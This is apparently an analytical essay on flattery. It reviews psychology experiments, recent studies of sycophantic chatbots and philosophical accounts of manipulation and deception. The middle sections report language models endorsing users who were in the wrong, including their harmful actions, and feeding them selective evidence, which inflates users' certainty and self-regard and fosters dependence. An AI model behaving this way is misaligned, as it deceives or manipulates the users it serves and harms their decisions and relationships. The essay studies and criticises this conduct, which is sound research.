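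Onlookers also judge the person who was flattered. Rogers and colleagues ran seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all, on what people think of a leader who does favours for a flatterer. They expected onlookers to find the flattery unconvincing and to assume that any sensible leader would too. If the leader then did the flatterer a favour, onlookers would conclude that the leader had not seen through the flattery and was naïve.

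The studies found that people often thought such leaders had naïvely fallen for flattery, which consistently hurt the leaders' reputation for competence. People who thought this also felt less committed to the leader and saw the organisation as less fair. Established leaders did not seem any warmer for doing the favour, but unfamiliar ones could, since a favour looks generous when people know little else about the leader.

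These studies measure what onlookers think a flattered leader believes, not what the leader actually believes. Rogers and colleagues allow that a leader may understand the flatterer's motives and grant the favour anyway, and their last study tested whether it matters that a leader appears to be aware of them. The boss in Shaw's remark, who enjoys being thought worth flattering, could therefore see through the flattery and still look like a fool to the whole office.

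Onlookers tend to assume, as Eylon and Heyd do, that flattery which works must have gone unnoticed.

### Flattery that people see through

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested that assumption in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Participants read a leaflet from a fictional department store that complimented them on their fashion sense. Someone writing a printed leaflet can't know how its readers dress, and a shop that praises their taste obviously hopes to sell them clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the flattery and the motive behind it.

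In one of the three experiments that HKUST (2010) describes, participants evaluated the leaflet and the store, some with only five seconds per question and others with no time limit. Those who had to hurry gave much more favourable answers.

Chan and Sengupta explain the difference by distinguishing explicit attitudes, which people control consciously, from implicit attitudes, which arise automatically and outside awareness. The compliment produces a good feeling about the store. People who have time to think correct for it, because they know the store has a motive for flattering them. But on Chan and Sengupta's account, the good feeling remains as an implicit attitude alongside the corrected explicit one.

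A time limit alone can't establish that, because people may have a single attitude that takes them more than five seconds to arrive at. The second experiment addresses this by adding a delay. Participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided straight away and 80% of those who came back three days later to choose.

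If the two stores were otherwise equally attractive, 54% is about what we would expect from people who had dismissed the flattery almost completely. After three days, the good feeling from the flattery had apparently outlasted the tendency to dismiss it.

In the third experiment, participants read something unfavourable about the store, such as that its prices were high or its range of clothes was small. This worsened their explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones. Chan and Sengupta also asked some participants to write about one of their own good qualities before they saw the leaflet, and the flattery had less effect on their implicit attitudes. Scientific American reports that people who first wrote about something they would like to change in themselves were more susceptible.

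This is the strongest evidence among these studies that flattery can influence people who are not deceived about the flatterer, but it isn't conclusive. The hurried participants also rated the store's sincerity more favourably, which seems to reflect a false belief. Perhaps people take a compliment at face value until they have time to think. Eylon and Heyd could then say that the flattery worked through a tacit belief in its honesty, which some participants later corrected.

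The results from the delay don't show which of these accounts is right. Participants may have remembered that the leaflet was a sales pitch and chosen the store because they had a good feeling about it anyway, or they may have forgotten why they had distrusted it. Asking them on the third day why the store had praised them would help distinguish the two. Even if they had forgotten, they may not have acquired a false belief, because someone who no longer remembers that a leaflet was insincere doesn't necessarily think it was sincere.

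The flattery may also have affected what participants believed about themselves. Scientific American suggests that people who dismiss a compliment may still think, deep down, that they look good. The leaflet gave them no evidence of this, so at worst the flattery strengthened a belief, presumably true for some of them, without giving them a reason for it.

The writing exercises matter because they changed participants' need for praise without changing the leaflet. Writing about their own good qualities weakened the leaflet's effect. We would expect this if the leaflet worked by satisfying a wish to feel good about oneself, since the exercise had already met that wish. It is not obvious why the exercise would have this effect if the leaflet worked by misleading people about the store. The inference isn't conclusive, because people who need a compliment less may also be less inclined to believe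 it.

One of the studies had 55 students, according to another account from HKUST. If the coupon experiment was about that size, with 27 or 28 people in each group, the gap between 54% and 80% would be only about two standard errors, roughly the minimum for conventional statistical significance. Nobody seems to have published a direct, independent replication. The claim that the good feeling outlasts the correction depends heavily on that gap, so it should be tested on more people.

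In *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), an artificial face on a screen gave participants sincere praise, flattery or a control message. Participants recognised the flattery and thought it less reliable than the sincere praise, but it still made them happier than the control message did and made them like the avatar more. Sincere praise increased both happiness and liking more than flattery did.

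People recognized the flattery and enjoyed it anyway. But they also rated it more reliable than the control message, which suggests they hadn't entirely dismissed it. Their happiness could have come from the pleasant words alone or from half believing them.

The study also measured how much each participant tended to seek praise. The more they sought it, the less their liking for the sincere avatar differed from their liking for the flattering one (r = −0.42). We would expect this if wanting approval makes people less particular about its source. However, the reported statistics imply only 31 participants, so the true correlation could be close to zero. The study found no such pattern in how happy the two kinds of praise made people.

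Chan and Sengupta have also applied their distinction to onlookers. Their later paper, *Observing flattery*, is about compliments that seem sincere, such as a salesperson telling another customer, after the sale, that she has fantastic fashion sense. They argue that an onlooker who thinks the compliment genuine has no objection, on reflection, to the person paying it. But onlookers also spontaneously compare themselves with the person being praised, and their immediate reaction to the flatterer is dislike. HKUST (2016) says this mixture of feelings could affect whether the onlooker buys anything.

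This is useful because the onlooker and the customer may both believe, correctly, that the salesperson means the compliment. The customer is pleased and the onlooker is put out because the salesperson has praised the customer's taste and not the onlooker's. Here the wish for approval affects how people feel about the salesperson even when they agree about the facts. The evidence comes from the same researchers, however, so it extends their earlier findings more than it independently confirms them.

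Seeing through flattery still reduces its effect, at least on considered judgments made at the time. Transparency was one of the factors in Gordon's meta-analysis, and *How Ingratiation Links to Counterproductive Work Behaviors* describes evidence that people who ingratiate themselves can seem untruthful and manipulative. Chan and Sengupta's participants also rated the store lower when they had time to think.

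That makes announced flattery look less harmless in the café owner's case than on the traditional account, where praise from someone who praises everybody changes little. An owner who has just read the warning will probably discount "What a wonderful plan!" and look at the budget. But if the results with the leaflet carry over to chatbots, a few days later the same owner may choose that chatbot over one that didn't flatter them, without having changed their mind about the compliment. Chan and Sengupta's participants had to work out the store's motive for themselves, so an explicit warning might protect people better, though its effect might also fade over the same three days.

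## What experiments show about flattery from machines

In some of the earliest experiments on flattery from computers, researchers told people that the praise meant nothing. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise (which they called flattery) or generic feedback. Flattered participants responded more positively than those who got generic feedback. But each group had only 13 or 14 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects and couldn't show that flattery works as well as sincere praise.

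Quintans's extracts from *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a later book by Nass, describe one such experiment, in which researchers told participants that the flattering computer could not evaluate their work. Its feedback was in fact random. Participants liked it as much as a computer that gave accurate feedback, and they considered it just as smart. Praise, whether or not it seemed sincere, also raised their opinion of their own performance.

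This is close to announced flattery, and the announcement doesn't seem to have protected people very well. Nobody misled them about the computer, so it would be odd to say anyone deceived them. Yet they thought better of their work because of praise that was no evidence of its quality. That supports the idea that flattery bypasses judgment. It doesn't show that flattery can work without creating an unfounded belief, because these participants had one about themselves.

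In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) describes an experiment he published in 2006, in which computers praised or criticised people for their performance on easy or hard tasks. When a person praises you for an easy task, it can sound like an insult, because it suggests they didn't expect you to manage it. Mishra reports that people loved the computer's praise, even through a very basic text interface. Enjoying praise isn't the same as believing it, so this finding is consistent with treating flattery as either manipulation or deception.

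In Japan, 浦郷 and 入戸野 found weaker effects in two experiments in which a computer gave participants flattering, critical or neutral messages. At the end, the computer asked them to update its database as much as they were willing to. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants didn't rate the flattering computer very highly, though it left them calmer and more relaxed. The type of message didn't affect whether they accepted the computer's suggestion or its request. People may feel indebted to a person who compliments them, but these participants apparently didn't feel indebted enough to a computer to do extra data entry for it. Flattery changed how they felt, but the experiments detected no other effect, so there is no sign of a false belief and little sign of manipulation.

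### When a chatbot takes the user's side

The computers in these experiments could only praise or criticize. A chatbot can also take your side in an argument with your sister, and most of the recent experiments are about this kind of side-taking.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often language models endorse what a user has done or proposes to do. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than humans did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions,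 such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the user 47% of the time.

The paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, since 49 is roughly the average of 48, 51 and 47. The Decoder reads the advice figures the same way, putting models 38 to 55 points above a human rate of 39%. If so, the average model endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. On ordinary requests for advice, the median model did so in 885 of 3,027 replies, so the rates leave out most of the replies.

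Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a written dilemma, based on a forum post whose author the forum's voters had condemned. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. All participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much endorsement changed these ratings on a seven-point scale.

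| Setting | Participants | What else the researchers varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma | 804 | Warm, human-like tone or neutral, machine-like tone | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Written dilemma | 801 | Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

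When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received an endorsement from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. People who received endorsements also rated the AI's replies 9 to 15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

The endorsing replies were flattering in the broad sense that people like to hear them, but they were judgments more than compliments. To say "You did what's right for you" is to tell someone that they acted well, which is much closer to telling the café's owner that the numbers are solid than to saying "A café! Oh, wow."

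Varying the tone of the replies was the closest these experiments came to testing enthusiasm alone, and it made no significant difference to how far people thought they were in the right or to their willingness to repair the relationship. Participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less and thought it worse, but its endorsement influenced those judgments just as much. This resembles the department store leaflet, whose flattery kept its effect despite people's doubts about the store. The cases differ, though, because telling people that an AI wrote a reply doesn't tell them that it would have endorsed them whatever they had done.

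If the forum's voters were right, participants who read the written dilemmas probably ended up with false beliefs, since the endorsements moved them away from the voters' verdict. It is harder to say whether this happened in the live chats, because nobody independent had judged those conflicts. Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, where people's beliefs would have room to move. Someone who feels more in the right after discussing an ambiguous quarrel may even be correct.

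Participants were more clearly mistaken about the chatbot. They often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest when the models were only echoing their views. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, endorsement had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser more objective. This fits the best version of the argument that chatbot flattery is deception, which is that the user wrongly believes the verdict depends on the merits of the case. On the whole, these experiments support the deception view. They also show that false verdicts influence people, which is compatible with the manipulation view.

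The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers instructed the comparison model for the written dilemmas to be critical of the user but still polite. Polite criticism presumably makes people feel less in the right, so the differences combine the effects of endorsement and criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit endorsement, which makes a neutral reply difficult to write.

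### Separating praise from agreement

A sycophantic chatbot usually tells users they are right, gives them reasons to think so, and is nice about it, all at once. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of these changes people's minds.

One preprint reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants. In one, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view of gun control and another to question it. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group talked about dogs and cats. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the questioning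 one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without instructions didn't significantly increase extremity.

Another of the experiments, with 1,183 people and three models, separated validation from information. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the validating and disagreeable chatbots each came in two versions, one that gave facts about the topic and one that gave none. Among people who got facts, those who talked to the validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeable one. Among people who got no facts, there was no difference. Validation instead accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

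A chatbot that told people they were right without backing it up was pleasant to talk to but seems not to have changed their political views. This is evidence against the claim that praise alone distorts judgment.

If the researchers split the participants evenly among the four chatbots and a control group, each group had about 237 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation but possibly not one much smaller. Even the full effect of a sycophantic chatbot was only a few points. People have also usually heard plenty of praise for their views on gun control already, so more of it may not change them much. Flattery could more easily change someone's opinion of their own café plan.

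Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to think themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. We would expect flattery to affect this kind of belief. If validation alone caused the change, then praise distorts people's judgment of themselves, even if it doesn't distort their judgment of politics.

A more extreme attitude to gun control isn't obviously a false belief. But participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased, even though the researchers had told those chatbots to take the user's side, and thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased. The chatbots' effect on attitudes therefore supports the deception view, with one-sided facts working as palters. Their effect on enjoyment is better evidence for the manipulation view, because people consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to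 talk to them. A company can bring users back this way without changing their minds about guns.

One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who has a hypothesis, $h^*$, and a chatbot that picks its examples from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the data we would expect if the hypothesis were true, instead of from the process that really generates the data. Suppose you are trying to work out which numbers from 1 to 100 a hidden rule allows. You suspect it allows only even numbers, but it allows all of them. Any particular even number is twice as likely under your rule as under the true one, because your rule has half as many numbers to choose from. If the chatbot shows you three even numbers because you expect them, and you take them for random examples, your odds in favour of your rule should go up by a factor of 2 × 2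 × 2 = 8. Three numbers picked at random from the true rule would have had a 7 in 8 chance of including an odd one, which would have disproved your rule.

In the paper's experiment, people who worked with an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third, though they varied a great deal. Every number the chatbot showed them was genuine, and their only mistake was to assume that nobody had selected the numbers for them. The selection misled them without any praise. It also worked through their reasoning, so it doesn't support the view that sycophancy bypasses judgment.

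Useful information can outweigh a flattering manner. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the ordinary chatbot used measurably sycophantic language, yet people who used it made less polarised choices on average. They were also more confident in their choices, and more accurate where there was a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it depolarised people less. The participants were in roughly the position of the café owner who gets true but selective praise, since the compliments came with information they could use. On average they seem to have made fewer mistakes, which supports neither view of what is wrong with flattery. The paper warns that politics and conflicts between groups may be different.

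Compliments can make people more careful. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its stance to the user's or kept its own. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, 224 participants discussed autonomous vehicles with it. When the complimentary chatbot adapted its stance, people found it less authentic and trusted it less, but when the neutral chatbot did so, the effect was the opposite.

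The people who trusted the neutral chatbot more, which agreed with them without complimenting them, were misled, because a chatbot that adopts whatever view you hold isn't giving an independent opinion. The people who also got compliments were rightly suspicious. So the false belief came from agreement without flattery, and flattery helped to expose it. This supports the deception view of sycophancy but makes flattery look like the less dangerous part. Sun and Wang describe the neutral version as a way of "manipulating users into over-trusting" language models, although the effect they call manipulation is a false belief.

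Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same thing in their experiment on tone. Endorsement increased people's trust in the adviser's integrity, but by less when the tone was warm. This interaction was only just statistically significant.

Outside the laboratory, a warm tone may be hard to separate from agreement with the user. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to be warmer and compared them with the originals. When users stated an incorrect belief along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed emotion, and 6.8 points when they expressed neither an incorrect belief nor emotion. A warm tone may do little harm to judgment by itself, but a company that trains its chatbot to be friendlier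 could also make it wrong more often.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people on how an agreeable chatbot affects users' relationships. All versions of the chatbot had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, and the neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because models tend to agree with users anyway, the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies.

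In a single conversation, people rated the sycophantic version of the AI higher than the neutral one on emotional support and, by a wider margin, on esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths). They didn't rate it significantly higher on information. In another of the studies, people who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. That expectation may well be accurate, since friends don't usually agree with everything.

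The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do some harm. At the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. They were also closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family when they wanted advice.

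The study also tested whether flattery distorted several beliefs. People who used the sycophantic version were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral version, but they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. This suggests some of the effect in the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues came from the criticism. Users of the sycophantic version didn't rate themselves more favourably against the average person, unlike participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues, but they showed a marginal tendency (p = 0.08) to rate themselves more favourably against specific people in their lives. In a separate study of 1,099 people, talking to the sycophantic version didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more.

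The sycophantic version did change how well people felt the chatbot understood them. People felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points with the neutral version, but by only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. Once the researchers accounted for this gap, the remaining effect on social satisfaction was no longer significant.

This is the best experimental evidence for the manipulation view. The chatbot changed how people felt about their friends, apparently by satisfying a wish that friends usually satisfy, and the researchers looked for false beliefs and mostly didn't find them. But the evidence concerns agreement, not praise. The sycophantic version's advice was also less prosocial and more self-focused, so the two groups received advice that differed in substance as well as style. The difference in satisfaction with friends was small and exploratory. The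 researchers also didn't experimentally vary how understood people felt, so the analysis can't prove that this feeling caused the drop in satisfaction.

Even if feeling understood by a chatbot is a mistake, people would make the same mistake about the neutral version. People can also feel understood by something, such as a song, without believing that it knows them.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have wanted to keep talking to it without illusions about its advice.

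### What people do when they notice

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. Readers formed a worse impression of chatbots that scored high on obsequiousness, which covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, and a better impression of chatbots that seemed excited. The researchers had also included statements about whether the chatbot seemed sincere, but dropped them because the answers didn't relate consistently to the rest of the scale. Thinking a chatbot sycophantic is apparently not the same as thinking it dishonest. These readers were onlookers, though, so they may have been more cynical about the compliments than the users were. The study didn't test whether the readers believed anything false, so it doesn't favour either the manipulation view or the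 deception view.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied users' own accounts of being flattered by ChatGPT rather than running an experiment. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, all from the second half of 2025, and sorted what users wrote about the chatbot's flattery into themes.

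Some users recognised flattery by its superlatives, especially in the opening line. Others tested for it by proposing business ideas they knew were weak, pretending to be somebody else, giving the same prompt to a rival chatbot, or asking the same question with a different slant to see whether the answer changed.

Roughly 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make the chatbot more critical. Some users who had noticed the flattery learned to ask questions without revealing which answer they hoped for. Some switched to another chatbot, and some stopped using AI for anything personal. Others skipped the compliments, including one who wrote that their eyes now jump automatically to where the content starts. A user like that has no false belief about the praise, and it isn't obvious that the praise influences them, though the people who dismissed the department store's leaflet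 might also have said that it didn't influence them.

ChatGPT's praise had convinced at least one user that their project would succeed. When the user found out how readily it praised things, they lost all motivation and gave the project up. This case clearly supports the deception view, and it shows that a false belief can do harm when it ends as well as while it lasts.

Noshin and colleagues roughly estimated, by searching for keywords, that 9.96% of the discussion was positive and 9.46% expressed serious concern. Many of the people who valued the chatbot's affirmation were dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, and some compared it to therapists' methods. If they know that the chatbot affirms nearly everyone and want it to, nobody has deceived them, and they might reasonably object to being told they were manipulated.

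These posts can't show how common any of this is. People who never notice the flattery don't write about it, and they are the ones a false belief would be most likely to affect.

One user who had stopped talking to AI about personal matters described how flattery can still appeal to someone who recognises it. The user wrote that out of loneliness you begin to accept it, and eventually you may find some value in its "humanity". In the same post, the user called this manipulation and, a little later, being deceived.

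## What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers have trouble distinguishing manipulation from deception. They largely agree on what deception is but have several rival accounts of manipulation, and whether a true compliment or a burst of enthusiasm can be manipulative depends on which account is right.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. It lists ten other tactics he might try, of the kind people commonly call manipulation. The first is to charm Tonya into wanting to please him. Others include nagging her, making her feel guilty, threatening to sulk, and making her doubt her own judgment. In "negging", Irving makes her feel bad about herself and presents the choice he wants as the way to feel better. Both charm and negging can work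 on her wish for approval.

This list is a problem for the rough definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's own assessment of reasons. Influence that literally bypassed Tonya's reasoning would be like a subliminal message that made her buy a Coke without any thought (real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work that way), and none of Irving's ten tactics is like that. If "bypassing" only means influencing somebody with something other than reasons, the definition covers far too much. It would include wearing a suit to a job interview, since one day's clothes are little evidence of what you are like the rest of the year.

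Some philosophers think manipulation can consist of pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he didn't. This resembles flattery because the patient wants his doctor's approval. But a flatterer usually gives approval in advance and doesn't threaten to withdraw it. Pressure explains flattery only when the compliment makes someone feel they owe something, and most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among others.

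### Four accounts

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence a choice manipulative insofar as it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Manipulation therefore comes in degrees, and Sunstein leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose because how much reflection is enough depends on the question. Warning a driver about a crash isn't manipulative, and calorie labels ordinarily aren't either. One of his examples is a television scene in which the advertising man Don Draper sells Kodak's slide projector as a time machine that takes people back to a place where they know they are loved. Draper manipulates without lying, though Sunstein thinks this case is fairly benign. Manipulation becomes a problem when people can justly complain that they had no fair chance to make up their own minds.

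Sunstein has since come to doubt that the everyday idea of manipulation has a precise definition, but he still thinks the matter is urgent. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he mentions AI and algorithms, and gives as one example people who are manipulated into spending hours on social media.

In a second account, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". They call an influence hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they say that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting people's "decision-making vulnerabilities". Suppose a shop's website learns that you buy more when you're tired and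 sends you its offers at midnight. You see the offers, but not why they came at that hour. The wish for approval could be another such vulnerability.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from varied cases, including a swindler's lie, Satan tempting Christ with bread, and the students who supposedly trained the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he moved toward the door. He thinks they all involve an attempt to lead someone astray. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to them when they are relevant. Desires should fit what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make things stand out only as much as they matter. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these away from its ideal.

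Sulking can be manipulative without involving any false belief. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knows this, but he is trying to make her give his preference more weight than it should have on her night.

The relevant ideals are those the influencer accepts. Noggle models this on lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. A person manipulates you if he tries to give you a belief, desire or emotion that he considers faulty, even if it isn't. Someone with mistaken standards who sincerely tries to bring you up to them doesn't manipulate you, though he may be doing something else wrong. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's definition with avoiding the disputes about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality that complicate other accounts.

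Moti Gorin's published definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". The definition adds that such influence needn't bypass or undermine the other person's rationality. Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* explains the idea by contrast with honest argument. If you are trying to persuade somebody and notice that your argument is unsound, you will normally stop, even if they seem convinced, because you wanted them to be convinced for good reasons. A manipulator would carry on, because he only wants the result.

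A manipulator may still use good reasons when they happen to work. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends the time until then giving you sound advice so that you will trust him. He would have stopped giving it if he had learned that you were gullible enough to believe the lie anyway. Gorin counts even the first piece of advice as manipulation.

### Whether manipulation has to deceive

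Philosophers disagree about how manipulation relates to deception. Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that all manipulation is deceptive. Noggle treats deception as one kind of manipulation, the kind that works on beliefs, so all deception is manipulative but some manipulation, such as Hansel's sulk, isn't deceptive. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, points out that these two types of view contradict each other. He argues that both are wrong and that deception and manipulation partially overlap.

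Manipulation without deception is fairly easy to find. In one of Gorin's cases, two colleagues are up for the same promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness in detail. He makes no secret of why, and she is never wrong about what he is doing. In a bad week she gives in, and he gets the job.

Deception without manipulation is harder to find, and whether it exists depends on the account of manipulation. A man who lies about his age out of vanity wants people to have a false belief but doesn't want them to do anything about it. On Noggle's account he manipulates them, because he tries to give them a faulty belief. Calling this manipulation seems strange, which somewhat favours Cohen's account, but people use the word so loosely that such intuitions are weak evidence.

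Cohen has also proposed that someone can cause a false belief on purpose without deceiving. In *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2017) he calls this "non-deceptive manipulation that causes false beliefs" and distinguishes it from deception by the method used to cause the belief. One of Sunstein's examples might illustrate it. A political advertisement shows ugly photographs of an opponent with frightening music behind them. Suppose the music helps give viewers the false belief that the opponent is dangerous, though it is no evidence of this. The traditional definition counts this as deception, but Cohen's category would let us say that the candidate used the music to manipulate viewers without deceiving them.

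Cohen's critics disagree with each other as well as with him. Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, argue that he defines both deception and manipulation incorrectly. They say that some manipulators use their victims' reasoning without interfering with it, and that deception under uncertainty must consist of covert manipulation. *Deceiving versus manipulating* argues instead that cases like Cohen's are even more common than he suggests.

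This dispute affects how we should classify one of the experiments on flattery from machines. Nass's participants knew that the computer couldn't evaluate their work, but its praise still raised their opinion of their performance. If a company built a chatbot to do that to people whose work was mediocre, the traditional definition would make it deception, because the company would have deliberately caused a false belief. With Cohen's category, we could call it manipulation that caused a false belief although nobody misled the users. So an inflated opinion caused by flattery that users were told about doesn't automatically support the view that flattery is a form of deception.

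Gorin describes a case close to true praise chosen to please. After a bad performance review, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, at the company party that her reorganisation of the distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, and so does she, having heard it from many other people. His opinion carries little weight with her. But he only wants to win her favour, and he would have said the same if he had thought the reorganisation was a disaster. Gorin says that Carlos is deceptive only about why he is talking to her.

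That is a more modest claim than Eylon and Heyd's argument that the flatterer passes off a counterfeit compliment, since Lucinda needn't be wrong about what the compliment is worth. But it still depends on her misreading Carlos's motive. If she recognizes his motive and warms to him anyway, like the boss in Shaw's remark, the flattery has worked even though the deception failed. On Gorin's account, Carlos manipulates her whether or not she sees through him.

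### The five replies under the four accounts

Suppose again that a person wrote the replies to the café's owner. He praised the menu in one reply because it deserved praise, and he wrote the other four to make the owner like him. His replies could influence what the owner does with their savings, and also how the owner feels about him and whether they ask him for advice again. The accounts sometimes imply that one of these influences is manipulative and the other is not.

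| Reply | Sunstein | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Gorin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False praise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen true praise | Not about the savings; unclear about liking | Yes, if the motive is what has to be hidden | Only if he thinks the liking would be undeserved | Yes, about liking |
| Bare enthusiasm | Not about the savings; unclear about liking | Yes, if the motive is what has to be hidden | Only if he thinks the excitement is out of place | Yes |
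| Announced flattery | To some degree, if it works despite the warning | No, unless it works later without the owner noticing | Yes, if he hopes it will work anyway | Yes |
| Earned praise | No | No | No | No |

False praise counts as manipulation on every account. The owner asked about their savings and heard that the numbers were solid. They could check the numbers, but they couldn't easily see why the flatterer said it. A lie is always manipulation on Noggle's account, and for Gorin it is enough that the flatterer would have said the same thing whatever the numbers were. Sunstein's account fits least well, because a lie can make someone think hard about bad information. Sunstein describes lying, deceiving and manipulating as overlapping but doesn't say exactly where. Still, a person who has to weigh false figures hasn't had a fair chance to decide.

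True but selective praise is harder for Sunstein's account to handle. The reply explains the high rent and the missing reserve, so the owner has what they need to think about their savings, but people don't usually deliberate about whether they like a writer. Sunstein admits in a footnote that some judgments are properly automatic, and gives immediate attraction to people as a plausible example. He says that influence on such judgments may also count as manipulation but leaves the question aside. Barnhill (2016), in a commentary on his essay, questions his definition and devotes a section to manipulating responses of this kind. Sunstein's omission matters a great deal for flattery because ingratiation affected liking most strongly in Gordon's meta-analysis.

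The difficulty for Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence view is what exactly has to be hidden. The owner can see the compliment, and most people know that compliments make them like whoever gives them. But the owner can't tell that this compliment is meant to please, even by rereading it, because earned praise would have the same wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a variant of the view that requires only the manipulator's intention to be hidden, not the influence itself. True praise chosen to please is manipulation on that variant, but it might not be on a strict reading of the original view.

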